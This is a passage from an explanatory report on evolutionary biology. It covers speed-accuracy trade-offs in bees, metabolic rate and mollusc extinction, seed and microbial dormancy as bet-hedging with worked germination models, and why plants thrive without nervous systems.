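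A similar pattern appears deeper in the visual system. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compared the same motion-sensing neuron in blowflies and flesh flies. The blowfly neuron carried 20% more information but fired about 45% more often to do so.

### When a quick, careless choice is better

An animal can also act faster by spending less time on each decision, but it then usually makes more mistakes. *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning* reports that bumblebees that took longer to choose between flowers chose more accurately. Some bees were consistently fairly quick and others consistently fairly careful. This could mislead researchers looking for general intelligence, because a careful bee may score well on every test without being better at learning.

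But a colony depends on how much sugar its bees collect, not on how accurately they choose flowers. *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics* measured each bee's performance by the sugar it collected per second. The good flowers in the experiment held about 4 milligrams of sugar and the poor ones about 0.8. Suppose, with invented times and error rates, that a careful bee takes six seconds per flower and picks a good one 90% of the time, while a careless bee takes four seconds and picks a good one 70% of the time. The careless bee collects 0.76 milligrams a second and the careful one 0.61, even though the careless bee makes three times as many mistakes per flower.

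The researchers also used dangerous flowers, where a model crab spider captured any bee that landed. If each wrong choice yielded no sugar and delayed the bee by 20 seconds, the careful bee would collect 0.45 milligrams of sugar a second and the careless one 0.28. With a real spider, a single mistake could kill the bee, so caution would be worth far more.

Bees sometimes gain from haste. In an experiment James Burns published in 2005, bumblebees that chose quickly and made more mistakes collected nectar faster than slower, more accurate ones. The more exploratory mouse lemurs described earlier may also gain from it.

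According to *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, honeybees rejected flowers faster than they accepted them, and wrongly rejected many more than they wrongly accepted. This is probably sensible, because a bee that skips a good flower can fly to the next one, whereas landing on a bad one wastes time or does greater harm. Speed and accuracy did not always conflict. When the bees accepted a flower, their correct choices were faster than their mistakes, presumably because good evidence makes a decision easier and more reliable.

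### Metabolism and extinction in molluscs

If a fast body takes so much energy to run, species with high energy needs might die out sooner. Strotz, Saupe and colleagues tested this in *Metabolic rates, climate and macroevolution* (2018), using 299 species of bivalves (such as clams) and gastropods (such as snails) from the western Atlantic. The fossils cover roughly the last five million years, during which 178 of the species went extinct. In both groups, the extinct species had higher basal metabolic rates than the survivors, meaning each animal needed more energy just to stay alive.

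To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers randomly relabelled species as extinct or surviving 10,000 times. A significant difference appeared in fewer than 2% of these trials. But when they divided the species by range, the link was clear only among those with narrow ranges. A widespread species can die out in one area and survive in another, which may matter more than how much each animal eats.

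iDigBio's *Research Spotlight* (2018) presented the result as showing that sluggish molluscs are more likely to persist. This goes too far. Nobody can measure the metabolism of a fossil, so the researchers calculated it from shell size and sea temperature. They also calculated it for the whole animal, whereas Healy and his colleagues used the rate per gram. A large clam that never moves could therefore score higher than a small, active snail. *Body-size evolution in gastropods across the Plio-Pleistocene extinction in the western Atlantic* points out that the higher rates in the study go with larger bodies.

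*Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits* (Rojas-Ariza, Strotz and Lieberman, 2026), by two of the original researchers and a colleague, compared metabolic rate with 13 other traits in 105 of the same species. Each extra milliwatt of metabolic rate reduced the odds of survival by about 11%, so a species with a 50% chance of surviving would fall to about 47%, but the true effect could be close to zero. The link was consistent only in bivalves, and none of the models for gastropods alone worked well enough to use.

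The new study used the metabolic rates from the old one, so it does not confirm them independently. Rojas-Ariza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate metabolism from body size. They think the most plausible cause is a shortage of food. When the Isthmus of Panama finally closed, about three million years ago, the nearby Atlantic became less productive, and animals that needed more energy may have run short first.

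Active animals did better in some earlier disasters. In *Organism activity levels predict marine invertebrate survival during ancient global change extinctions*, Clapham scored the activity of 3,986 genera of bottom-living sea animals based on how they fed and moved. More active genera were more likely to survive three of four crises between the Permian and the Jurassic, including the two largest. Activity made little difference in the quieter periods between crises.

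*Differences in physiological tolerance to global warming caused the Permian-Triassic transition* links the extinctions in the worst of these crises, 252 million years ago, to warming and a loss of oxygen. Marquez, Penn and colleagues tested living relatives of the groups that suffered most, as Lehmann explains in *Ancient Ocean Survivors Help Reveal What Really Caused Earth's Worst Mass Extinction*. These included brachiopods, which have two shells but are not closely related to clams. These slow animals tolerate low oxygen well in cool water, but as the water warms they need more oxygen, and their bodies can't increase the supply enough. Active animals already have the equipment to do so. Only about 400 species of brachiopod remain, compared with at least 10,000 species of bivalve.

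Activity may help only up to a point. *Gastropods underwent a major taxonomic turnover during the end-Triassic marine mass extinction* found that in another of the crises Clapham studied, about 201 million years ago, 43% of bivalve genera and subgenera died out, compared with 57% of gastropods. Nearly all ammonoids, which were swimming relatives of squid, also died out, so the most mobile of these molluscs suffered the heaviest losses. Clapham's sample left out ammonoids because they did not live on the seabed, and it included many animals that hardly moved. Both studies cite warmer water with less oxygen, Clapham's to explain why active animals survived and the gastropod study to explain why they died.

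## Dormant organisms and the advantage of waiting

When food runs short, organisms that need a lot of energy are likely to starve first. Some organisms avoid starvation through dormancy, a reversible state of very low activity in which they use almost no energy until conditions improve. A dormant seed or spore does not grow or reproduce, so an active rival will outbreed it while conditions are good. Yet dormancy is common. *Dormancy in the origin, evolution and persistence of life on Earth* (Webster and Lennon, 2025) lists examples among viruses, bacteria, fungi, plants, insects, fish and mammals. These groups do not share one set of genes for it, which suggests that dormancy evolved many times.

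Biologists call a reserve of dormant individuals a seed bank, even when it consists of bacteria. It can be larger than the active population. *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy* (Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues, 2021) reports that 90% or more of the bacteria and fungi in soil can be dormant. Webster and Lennon estimate that the seabed holds about 10²⁸ endospores, the tough dormant cells that some bacteria form. That would be at least a tenth of all bacteria and archaea, the other main group of simple single-celled organisms. The 2021 paper gave a figure ten times higher, so both estimates are rough.

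### Entering and leaving dormancy

Some organisms become dormant in response to a cue. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* usually reproduce without mating, but under stress the females of some species produce males, mate with them and lay resting eggs. Eggs of small crustaceans and other zooplankton have hatched after more than 100 years in lake mud.

Other organisms become dormant by chance. In many bacterial populations, random differences in gene activity make a few cells dormant while conditions are still good. Biologists think this is how some cells, known as persisters, survive antibiotics without any mutation that makes them resistant.

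Cues and chance also affect when dormancy ends. Some seeds germinate only after soil has scraped their coats or a mammal has eaten and excreted them. But *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (Abley, Goswami and Locke, 2024) describes genetically identical seeds that germinate at different times in the same conditions. According to one hypothesis, bacteria that wake at random act as scouts. They die or become dormant again if conditions are bad, and may signal to the others to wake if conditions are good.

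The main disadvantage of dormancy is lost reproduction. A *Bacillus* cell takes about eight hours to make a spore, and after a certain point it cannot stop. In that time, a cell that divided every 20 minutes could leave nearly 17 million descendants. A bacterium that forms a spore in response to a false alarm therefore falls far behind rivals that keep dividing.

Waiting is also dangerous. Dormant organisms accumulate molecular damage, and most need some energy to repair it. Animals eat them, microbes infect them, and soil can bury them too deep to emerge. Lennon and colleagues cite a desert annual in which fewer than 10% of seeds survived more than five years.

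### How many seeds should germinate?

Annual plants live for only one growing season, so only their seeds survive from one year to the next. Each seed can germinate and produce more seeds, in numbers that depend on the weather, or stay dormant and risk dying in the soil. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), Dan Cohen used a model to work out what share of seeds should germinate for the population to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

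Take an invented case in which good and bad years are equally likely and seeds cannot tell which is coming. A seed that germinates yields five new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed has a 0.9 chance of surviving the year. If a share g of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds is multiplied by

5g + 0.9(1 − g) in a good year

0.9(1 − g) in a bad year

| Share that germinates | Good year | Bad year | Average | Long-run growth per year |
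|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 39% | 2.50 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 2.95 | 0.45 | 1.70 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 4.18 | 0.18 | 2.18 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |

A plant whose seeds all germinate each year leaves the most descendants on average, but its line dies out in the first bad year. Rees (1994) points out that a plant whose seeds never germinate also dies out, but more slowly, as its seeds die in the soil. The best share of seeds to germinate each year therefore lies between none and all.

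The last two columns differ because growth multiplies from year to year, as in Brandon's example of the steady and erratic lines. When half the seeds germinate, one good year and one bad year multiply the population by 2.95 × 0.45, or about 1.33. This is equivalent to multiplying it by about 1.15 each year, the square root of 1.33. That yearly figure is the geometric mean, and a single very bad year lowers it far more than it lowers the ordinary average. The best share to germinate is 3.2/8.2, or about 39%, because it makes the product of the two yearly figures largest.

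Over ten good years and ten bad ones, 1,000 seeds would become about 23,600 if 39% germinated each year, but only about 58 if 80% did, even though the yearly growth rates would have a higher average at 80%. Holding seeds back is a form of bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average success in exchange for less variation.

Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain. If every seed in the invented example germinates, the expected number after ten years is about 9,500 for each seed at the start. But 1,023 out of 1,024 such lines will have died out in a bad year. The average is misleading because it is high only due to the remaining line, which has almost ten million seeds.

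If bad years always yield nothing, the best share has a simple formula:

g = p − (1 − p)s/(Y − s)

where p is the chance of a good year, s is the yearly survival of dormant seeds and Y is the yield in a good year. When the yield is very large, the best share is close to p, so a plant that can expect nine good years in ten should germinate nearly 90% of its seeds. It should hold back more when good years are rarer or less productive.

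Waiting is an advantage only if bad years are severe. In the example, a plant that still left half a seed on average in a bad year would do best to germinate every seed. Dormant seeds also have to survive well, because if the share surviving each year fell below about 69%, the population would shrink however many germinated. A plant with fragile seeds would have to cope with bad years in some other way.

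### Desert plants that spread their risk

Winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert face a choice much like the one in the model. They germinate after autumn and winter rain, flower in early spring and die before the heat of May. If too little rain follows, many die without leaving seeds.

*Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable, 2016) covers 12 species on a hill in Tucson, Arizona, where researchers have followed individual plants since 1982. They visited the plots after every rain in the germination season, mapped the new seedlings, recorded how many seeds each plant produced, and took soil cores to count the seeds that had not germinated. The average share of seeds that germinated in a year ranged from 9% in one small member of the daisy family to 69% in a relative of garden geraniums.

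To find the best germination share for each species, the researchers used these records in a model that included competition between seedlings. They introduced a rare variant with a different share, simulated 1,500 years of weather drawn from the real records, and let the variant take over if it grew faster. They repeated this until no variant could spread. The final shares closely matched those observed in the desert.

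Seeds might also fail to germinate because too little water reached them, so a low germination rate alone would not show bet-hedging. A comparison between species is more convincing. The University of Arizona's Desert Laboratory reports that, among 12 species, those whose reproduction varies more with rainfall have a smaller share of seeds that germinate, as the model predicts. This evidence is observational and covers few species, but it also agrees with the long record of individual plants.

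The best share can also change with the climate. Ortiz-Ross (2025), in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, introduces research by William Cuello and colleagues on how shifting rainfall affects these plants. In the invented example, if only 40% of years were good, the best share would drop from 39% to about 27%, and plants that kept the old share would barely maintain their numbers.

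### Waiting out the competition

Dormancy can help even where the weather never changes. Lennon and colleagues describe a model in which a new species arrives in a habitat that a faster-breeding one has already filled. Crowding kills members of both species, but some members of the new one become dormant instead of dying and wake later. The new species can take over if

a₁ < a₂/(1 − p)

where a₁ and a₂ are the growth rates of the resident and the newcomer without crowding, and p is now the chance that a newcomer escapes death from crowding by becoming dormant. If 30% escape in this way, the newcomer can replace its rival while growing as little as 71% as fast. The faster breeder would win in an empty habitat, but once the habitat is full, surviving the crowding matters more.

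A dormant stage does not always help a lineage last, though. Lennon and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 kinds of plant. Those with physical dormancy, where a hard coat keeps water out of the seed, had such high extinction rates that they lost species faster than they gained them. Plants whose dormancy depends on the seed's physiology or an undeveloped embryo gained species faster than plants with no dormancy. Because the study is a comparison, other differences between the plants may explain these results.

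### The longest waits

Date palm seeds provide the best evidence for dormancy lasting about 2,000 years. *Origins and insights into the historic Judean date palm* (Sallon, Cherif and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of plants grown from seeds found at archaeological sites in the Judean desert. Archaeology's *2,000-Year-Old Date Seeds Sprout in Israel* (2020) reports that six of 32 seeds germinated. The oldest dated from between the fourth and first centuries BC, and the youngest from the first or second century AD. A date stone is large enough for researchers to date a piece of the seed itself rather than rely on the age of the surrounding soil.

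*Assessing Extreme Seed Longevity* identifies date palm seeds as the longest-lived mature seeds on record. Most other recorded lifespans are much shorter, such as the 218 to 270 years for some South African seeds in historic collections. Smithsonian Magazine suggests that the dry air near the Dead Sea may have helped preserve the date seeds. Waiting so long probably did not increase the palms' fitness, because the seeds lay in ruins until people planted them. Lennon and colleagues point out that dormancy affects fitness only if organisms revive often enough under natural conditions.

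Some small animals can also survive long periods of inactivity. Bdelloid rotifers, which are less than half a millimetre long, live in moss, soil and temporary pools. *Back to the roots, desiccation and radiation resistances are ancestral characters* explains that these rotifers can dry out at any stage of life, then start moving and reproducing again when water returns.

*A living bdelloid rotifer from 24,000-year-old Arctic permafrost* (Shmakova, Malavin and colleagues, 2021) describes rotifers revived from a core drilled 3.5 metres below the surface in Siberia. Earlier reports of rotifers surviving freezing covered only six to ten years. The radiocarbon date of 23,960 to 24,485 years comes from organic matter in the frozen soil, not the animals, so it applies to them only if they froze when the soil did and no modern rotifer got into the sample.

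The researchers had evidence for both. Particles as small as bacteria cannot move through ice-cemented ground, so a much larger rotifer is unlikely to have worked its way down. They also found a fragment of rotifer DNA in the same piece of core that closely resembled DNA from the living animals, though this evidence came from a single pair of sequence readings. The revived rotifers were not clearly better at surviving a week at −15°C than modern relatives from ten other species, so their long survival may have depended on ordinary rotifer biology and unusually stable cold.

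Tardigrades, tiny animals with eight legs, have a similar ability. They survive extreme conditions mainly while dormant, and their well-documented survival records run to decades. Records for nematode worms also ran to decades before researchers revived some from permafrost. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost* gives earlier records of 25.5 years in frozen moss and 39 years in a dried plant collection. These periods are shorter than those claimed for the permafrost worms but easier to trust, because people knew when the dormancy began.

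Some revived bacterial spores are claimed to be much older. Webster and Lennon cite endospores revived from permafrost more than a million years old, and the nematode paper mentions a *Bacillus* spore from a bee preserved in amber for 25 to 40 million years. Here too, the ages are those of the permafrost and the amber, and the spores could be younger. *Bacillus* spores are common in dust and very hard to kill, so researchers have to rule out a modern spore that got in through a crack or during handling. The amber claim needs especially strong evidence because the spore's supposed age is at least a thousand times that of the rotifers.

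### Dormant, or living very slowly?

An organism that looks dormant may still be feeding and repairing itself very slowly. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* uses "dormancy" only for a low but measurable metabolism and calls a complete stop "cryptobiosis", but Lennon and colleagues treat cryptobiosis as a kind of dormancy. Stopping metabolism completely removes the need for food, but it also prevents an organism from repairing damage as it occurs, which a slowly metabolising organism can do for as long as its food lasts.

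*Aerobic microbial life persists in oxic marine sediment* (Morono, Ito and colleagues, 2020) describes microbes that may live slowly. They came from clay and ooze beneath the South Pacific, where so little food sinks to the seabed that a cubic centimetre of sediment may hold only a few hundred cells. The researchers gave the microbes food containing rare forms of carbon and nitrogen, then measured how much 6,986 individual cells had absorbed. Most had absorbed some, and in some samples the number of cells rose ten-thousandfold within 68 days.

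The oldest sediment sampled came from about 75 metres below the seabed and was 101.5 million years old, according to a model based on cobalt in the clay. The clay's pores are only about 0.02 micrometres wide, far narrower than a typical bacterium, and hard layers lie above the oldest samples, so the microbes have probably been there since shortly after the sediment formed. A chemical tracer in the drilling fluid showed no contamination of the oldest sample. These findings are good evidence that a community has lasted for about 100 million years, but the individual cells could be much younger if their ancestors occasionally divided.

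Morono and colleagues argue that the microbes stayed active throughout. They found few spore-forming species, and many cells responded quickly to food. The sediment also contains oxygen, which the microbes seem to use extremely slowly. But many microbes become dormant without making spores, and a cell's response to food in a laboratory does not show whether it was active before. The community may have combined slow activity with periods of dormancy. Either way, it persisted for a very long time while leaving very few descendants.

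### When prediction beats waiting

Holding back a fixed share of seeds makes sense when a plant has no information about the coming year's conditions. A plant that could predict them would do better. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*, Cohen extended his model to organisms with some information about future conditions.

Return to the invented plant and give it a cue, such as the amount of early rain, that correctly indicates a good or bad year some of the time. The plant can now germinate one share of its seeds after a favourable cue and another after an unfavourable one. These are the best shares:

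| How often the cue is right | Share after a favourable cue | Share after an unfavourable cue | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 39% | 39% | 1.17 |
| 60% | 51% | 27% | 1.20 |
| 80% | 76% | 2% | 1.42 |
| 90% | 88% | 0% | 1.67 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.12 |

A plant that ignores the cue and always germinates 39% of its seeds multiplies its seeds by 1.17 a year, however reliable the cue is. If the cue is right 60% of the time, a rival that uses it has a yearly growth factor only about 2% higher, and would do better without sensors if building and running them reduced growth by more than that. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the rival would have about 35 times as many seeds as the first plant after ten years, provided that sensing did not reduce its growth.

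Even then, the rival should keep some seeds dormant after a favourable cue. If they all germinated, a false cue would end the line, and one comes in about one year in 20. A plant with good but imperfect information therefore still needs a reserve, though a smaller one. The desert annuals seem to combine the two strategies. Gremer and colleagues found that varying germination from year to year brought substantial benefits over germinating a fixed share of seeds, but that the plants predicted conditions too poorly to do without bet-hedging.

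The best way to use dormancy also depends on how often conditions change. Lennon and colleagues describe a model that compares three strategies. If good and bad conditions each last many generations, organisms do best to respond after a change, because a late response wastes only a small part of each period. If conditions switch almost every generation, good conditions are a sign that bad ones will follow, so organisms should become dormant while conditions are still good. Between these extremes, switching in and out of dormancy at random works best, because changes are too frequent for a late response and too irregular to anticipate. If conditions are good most of the time, organisms do best without dormancy.

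As with learning, the benefits of sensing outweigh its drawbacks only if the surroundings provide reliable information. Shortening days are a dependable sign of winter, and an insect can use them to become dormant before the first frost. A desert seed in December has no equally good sign of how much rain will fall by March, so a more sophisticated sensor would not help it much.

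## How plants succeed without a nervous system

The desert annuals spread their risk without neurons. No plant has neurons, yet plants make up most of the living matter on Earth. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates how many gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon each kingdom of life contains. It measures carbon because total weight depends so much on water. A jellyfish, for example, is about 95% water (Encyclopedia of the Environment, *Distribution of biomass on the planet*).

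| Group | Best estimate (gigatonnes of carbon) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 375–540 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 7–700 |
| Fungi | 12 | 4–36 |
| Archaea | 7 | 0.5–90 |
| Protists (amoebas, many algae and others) | 4 | 1–16 |
| Animals | 2 | 0.4–10 |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 0.01–4 |

The total is about 550 gigatonnes. The plant figure is the most reliable because it combines independent sources, including national forest surveys and satellite measurements of tree height. Researchers convert the heights to biomass using trees measured on the ground. For ocean bacteria, they multiplied the average number of cells at each depth by the volume of water and the carbon in a typical cell. Few people have sampled the deep rock and sediment where most bacteria live, so the figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten. The researchers put the probability that plants outweigh every other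 kingdom at about 90%.

About 70% of plant biomass consists of stems and trunks, which are mostly wood and have little metabolic activity. Plants would still have the most biomass if we left out these parts and the slow-living microbes deep underground, with about 150 gigatonnes of roots and leaves compared with 12 of fungi and 9 of bacteria.

Later work has mostly revised the figure for microbes. *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* (2018) puts all bacteria and archaea at 23 to 31 gigatonnes, well below the 77 in the table. If that is right, plants make up about 90% of living matter instead of 80%. The plant total seems to have changed little in recent decades. Bar-On, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Recent gains in global terrestrial carbon stocks* that land took up about 35 gigatonnes of carbon between 1992 and 2019, mostly in dead matter and soil. Living plants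 accounted for only about 1 gigatonne, according to *New Global Carbon Data Revives the "Missing Sink" Problem*.

### Why neurons would seldom help a plant

An animal's food is usually concentrated in a few places, and some of it can flee. When a fox hunts a rabbit, a moment's delay can mean a missed meal for the fox or death for the rabbit. But light and carbon dioxide reach a plant from all around, and a leaf that turns towards the sun an hour late loses only an hour of light. Plants compete for light by growing taller and covering more space, and quick decisions help little with either.

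*Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019) argues that plants evolved to use energy very efficiently. A plant cell grows largely by filling with water, which takes much less energy than making protein. Nervous tissue would add a large and constant demand for energy, and it would have few fast movements to control, because plants have no muscles and stiff walls surround their cells. Faster decisions would also be of little use for responses that depend on growth, which can take a day.

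Plants can't flee, so they respond to threats by changing their growth and chemistry. They can also survive injuries that would kill most animals, because they are made of repeated parts, such as leaves, branches and roots, that they can replace. New parts grow from meristems, which are groups of dividing cells at the tips of shoots and roots and elsewhere. A shrub can therefore regrow after a deer eats half of it. A plant that depended on a brain would be easier to kill, because it could not replace that organ.

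Flowering plants need to get pollen to distant targets, and many use animals to carry it. Taiz and his colleagues point out that these plants therefore don't need to evolve an animal's mobility themselves. A plant that feeds nectar to a bee benefits from the bee's nervous system without growing one.

Animals that stay in one place provide a rough test of this reasoning. Sponges filter food from the water and have no neurons, and sea squirts break down most of their larval nervous system when they settle. Sea anemones also hardly move, but they catch passing prey and have a simple nerve net. Catching moving food seems to make neurons worthwhile even for a stationary animal.

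Ancestry may also matter. The ancestors of land plants already had rigid cell walls and made food from light, so they may never have produced variants from which a nervous system could evolve. Plants' way of life explains why they would gain little from neurons, but it does not prove that such variants ever existed for natural selection to act on.

### How plants send signals

When a caterpillar bites a leaf of thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists often study, the damaged tissue releases glutamate, which also carries signals between neurons in mammals. The glutamate opens channels similar to animal glutamate receptors in nearby cells. Calcium levels in those cells rise, the voltage across their membranes changes, and these changes spread through the veins to other leaves. Those leaves activate defence genes before the caterpillar reaches them.

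*Breaking Bad News*, a review of how plants respond to wounds, describes mutants that lack two of these channels. Their wounded leaves react normally, but the electrical signal does not reach neighbouring leaves. In plants that lack a third channel, the signal spreads to leaves it would not normally reach. *Signaling Role of Glutamate in Plants* reports that losing one of the first two channels also weakens defences against herbivores. Because these mutants differ from other plants of their species mainly in one or two genes, they provide better evidence that information processing helps plants than a comparison between species could. However, they show the effect on defence, not on how many seeds a plant produces.

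An older experiment, described in *Merging Signaling with Structure*, tested whether the message was chemical or electrical. Researchers wounded a seedling's first leaf and cooled its stalk to slow the flow of chemicals out of the leaf. The rest of the seedling still activated genes for proteins that interfere with insects' digestion, and this activity matched the electrical response. Researchers have since found more parts of the system, including glutathione, a second molecule that can start the calcium signal (*Glutathione triggers leaf-to-leaf, calcium-based plant defense signaling*).

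The wound signal in thale cress travels at roughly a millimetre a second. Taiz and his colleagues give a range of 0.5 to 100 metres a second for nerve impulses, so even a slow nerve is about 500 times as fast. Some plant signals are faster than the wound signal. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems*, by the plant physiologist Anthony Trewavas, cites early measurements by Jagadish Chandra Bose of 12 to 40 centimetres a second.

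A faster signal would probably do little for thale cress. At a millimetre a second, a warning takes 100 seconds to travel 10 centimetres. A hypothetical caterpillar that takes an hour to eat a leaf would have eaten less than 3% of the first leaf, and none of the second, by the time the warning arrived. A nerve could save at most that 3%, and probably less, because the plant still needs time to make its defensive chemicals.

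### A plant that gains from speed

Most plants respond to touch by slowly changing how they grow. *Stretch-activated ion channels identified in the touch-sensitive structures of carnivorous Droseraceae plants* gives two reasons why a few evolved rapid movements: to deter herbivores, as the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica* does by folding its leaves, and to catch animals. The Venus flytrap grows in poor soil and gets nutrients from insects, which can escape before a slow trap closes.

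Each half of a flytrap leaf has a few trigger hairs. When an insect bends one, it sets off an electrical impulse and raises calcium inside the cells. The calcium then starts to fall, but a second impulse within about 30 seconds raises it enough to close the trap. Water moving within the leaf bends it slightly, then the curved halves flip from one stable shape to another, like a popped contact lens. According to *Physical intelligence as a new paradigm*, this takes about a tenth of a second. The movement is quick because the leaf has already stored the energy in its shape.

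According to the same paper, closing after a single false touch would waste time and energy. Suppose, for illustration, that debris hits a hair at random, once an hour on average. A trap that closed at every touch would close falsely about 24 times a day. The chance of another piece arriving within 30 seconds is only about 0.8%, so a trap that needs two touches would close falsely about once in five days. An insect that bumps a hair every ten seconds on average has about a 95% chance of touching one again in time. The flytrap therefore avoids nearly all false alarms and misses few insects, using only a chemical that builds up and fades.

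A Venus flytrap needs two impulses to close, but a single touch can produce both under certain conditions. Burri, Saikia and colleagues (2020) found this in *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* by modelling the trigger hair and measuring its movement with a tiny force-sensing robot.

The flytrap is fast for a plant, and bladderworts, which suck prey into underwater traps, are faster still. Both evolved this speed without neurons, but it is limited to a single action with a fixed trigger. A flytrap cannot use its speed to escape a grazing animal or pursue an insect that got away.

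### Are plants intelligent?

Biologists disagree about whether such abilities amount to intelligence, partly because they define the word differently. Taiz and his colleagues note that there are at least 70 definitions. They accept that every organism is intelligent if the word means the ability to receive and process information from the environment, and add that even chloroplasts, the structures inside plant cells that capture light, might then qualify. They object to stronger claims, for example that plants learn as animals do, have something like a brain in their root tips, or are conscious.

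Trewavas accepts that plants have no anatomical brain but argues that they may have its functional equivalent. In his view, animals evolved fast nerves because they move to find food and avoid predators, while a plant can coordinate itself through many separate meristems. In *Plant intelligence dux*, he accuses Taiz and other critics of exaggeration and error. The philosopher Paco Calvo and the neuroscientist Karl Friston argue in *Predicting green* that an organism doesn't need neurons to predict its surroundings. It needs signals that carry expectations one way and corrections the other, and they think that plant tissues might provide these. Experiments have to show whether plants actually make such predictions.

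Monica Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings in a Y-shaped maze and trained them for three days with a fan and a blue light, either in the same arm or in opposite arms. Peas grow towards blue light but normally have no reason to grow towards moving air. On the fourth day, with the light off, about 65% grew towards the fan if it had shared an arm with the light, or away from it if it had been in the opposite arm, as they would if they had learned to associate the two. Pavlov's dogs learned in a similar way to associate a sound with food.

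Taiz and his colleagues question the comparison group, in which all the seedlings, given neither fan nor light, grew into the arm where the light had last been. They suspect that the tips had already entered that arm during training, and that the maze then stopped them from growing straight up again. In a later attempt that kept the tips out of the arms, the comparison seedlings grew into either arm at random, with perhaps a slight tendency to follow the previous light. If about 50% of seedlings would grow into the arm last lit without learning, rather than 100%, then 65% is much weaker evidence. The result could still reflect learning, but other laboratories need to repeat it before anyone can rely on it.

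Better experiments could settle whether peas learn, but not what to call the rest of a plant's behaviour. Taiz and his colleagues argue against the idea of a root-tip brain, pointing out that shoot tips, leaves and fruit also control growth elsewhere in the plant, so there is no reason to single out the root. Some of the dispute is about wording. Taiz and his colleagues criticise claims that plants have equivalents of neurons, while *Anaesthetics and plants*, which takes the other side, replies that nobody claimed plants have true neurons, only cells with some of the same properties.

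Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, proposes a middle position. She would call an organism cognitive only if it combines several signals, selects flexibly among responses, uses information after the stimulus has gone, and adjusts as a whole in ways that a simple reflex cannot explain. She thinks this supports a minimal kind of plant cognition without consciousness or mental images. The flytrap clearly uses information for about 30 seconds after a stimulus has gone, but it has so few possible responses that the case for flexible selection is weaker.

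| What counts as intelligence | Do plants have it? | What their success then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and processing information | Yes, like every organism | Nothing about its value, as no organism lacks it |
| Rosciglione's minimal cognition | Probably, to some degree | Simple, distributed processing can be enough |
| Learning, solving problems and responding flexibly across situations | They respond flexibly, but the evidence for learning is weak | Organisms can be very abundant with little of it |

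This report uses the last definition for animals, which makes plants a good example of abundance without much intelligence. Someone who prefers the first could attribute the same 450 gigatonnes to intelligence, but would have to say the same of bacteria and fungi. On either definition, plants survive with far less flexible behaviour than a crow or a monkey, and there is little reason to think a crow's brain would help them.

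*Debunking a myth* maintains that consciousness is a separate question. Taiz told Science News (*Plants don't have feelings and aren't conscious, a biologist argues*) that awareness would use too much of a plant's energy for too little benefit.

### Trees that live for thousands of years

Some plants also live much longer than any large-brained animal. The oldest known bristlecone pines have lived for nearly 5,000 years and some giant sequoias for more than 3,000. Most of an old trunk is dead wood, which supports the tree without needing food. The living parts are much younger because the meristems keep producing new leaves, roots and wood. A bristlecone can lose most of its bark and survive on one strip that connects a few roots to a few branches.

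A tree must also escape fire, rot and insects for all that time. Bristlecones grow slowly and produce dense, resinous wood that resists decay. Many stand far apart on cold, dry slopes, where fires spread poorly and fungi grow slowly. Thick bark protects sequoias from fire. Even small risks add up over such periods. If 1% of adult trees died each year, only about one in 23,000 would live another 1,000 years. At 0.1% a year, more than a third would, and about one in 120 would live another 4,800 years.

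Natural selection can favour such long lives for much the same reason as in elephants. An established tree is relatively safe, while almost all seedlings die. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tree in a stable forest produces 10,000 seeds a year for 1,000 years. On average, only one of its ten million seeds will grow to replace it. A tree that survives a run of bad years can still benefit from a rare good one, as a dormant seed can.

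The disadvantage is that tree populations adapt genetically very slowly. In the earlier example, a variant with a 1% advantage took about 500 generations to make up more than 99% of a population. With a generation time of 100 years, that is about 50,000 years, more than four times the time since the last ice age.

Long-lived trees slow evolutionary change even when selection is strong, because surviving adults keep their genes in the population long after the conditions that favoured those genes have gone. Suppose the climate changes and every seedling that survives afterwards carries a better-suited genetic variant. If 1% of adults die each year and seedlings replace them, only about 39% of the adults will carry the variant after 50 years. If 0.1% die each year, the figure is about 5%. In an annual species with no seeds stored in the soil, all the adults could carry it after one year.

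Slow reproduction can leave trees vulnerable to new diseases. A fungus from Asia reached North America around the start of the twentieth century and killed billions of American chestnuts within about 50 years. The fungus spreads and reproduces much faster than the trees, so they had little time to evolve resistance.

Trees can adapt, although slowly. A single tree can produce millions of varied seeds, so selection among seedlings can be severe, and pollen can bring useful genes from far away. Individual trees also adjust their growth and defences during their lives. These adjustments help during a dry decade, but a tree cannot adjust to conditions beyond its tolerance or move somewhere cooler.

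### What biomass leaves out

Plants are abundant partly because of their position in the food chain. They capture the energy that nearly all land animals, fungi and soil microbes depend on, and each organism that eats another uses up much of the energy it takes in. Encyclopedia of the Environment gives estimates of about 450 gigatonnes of carbon in land plants and about 20 in everything that feeds on them, directly or indirectly.

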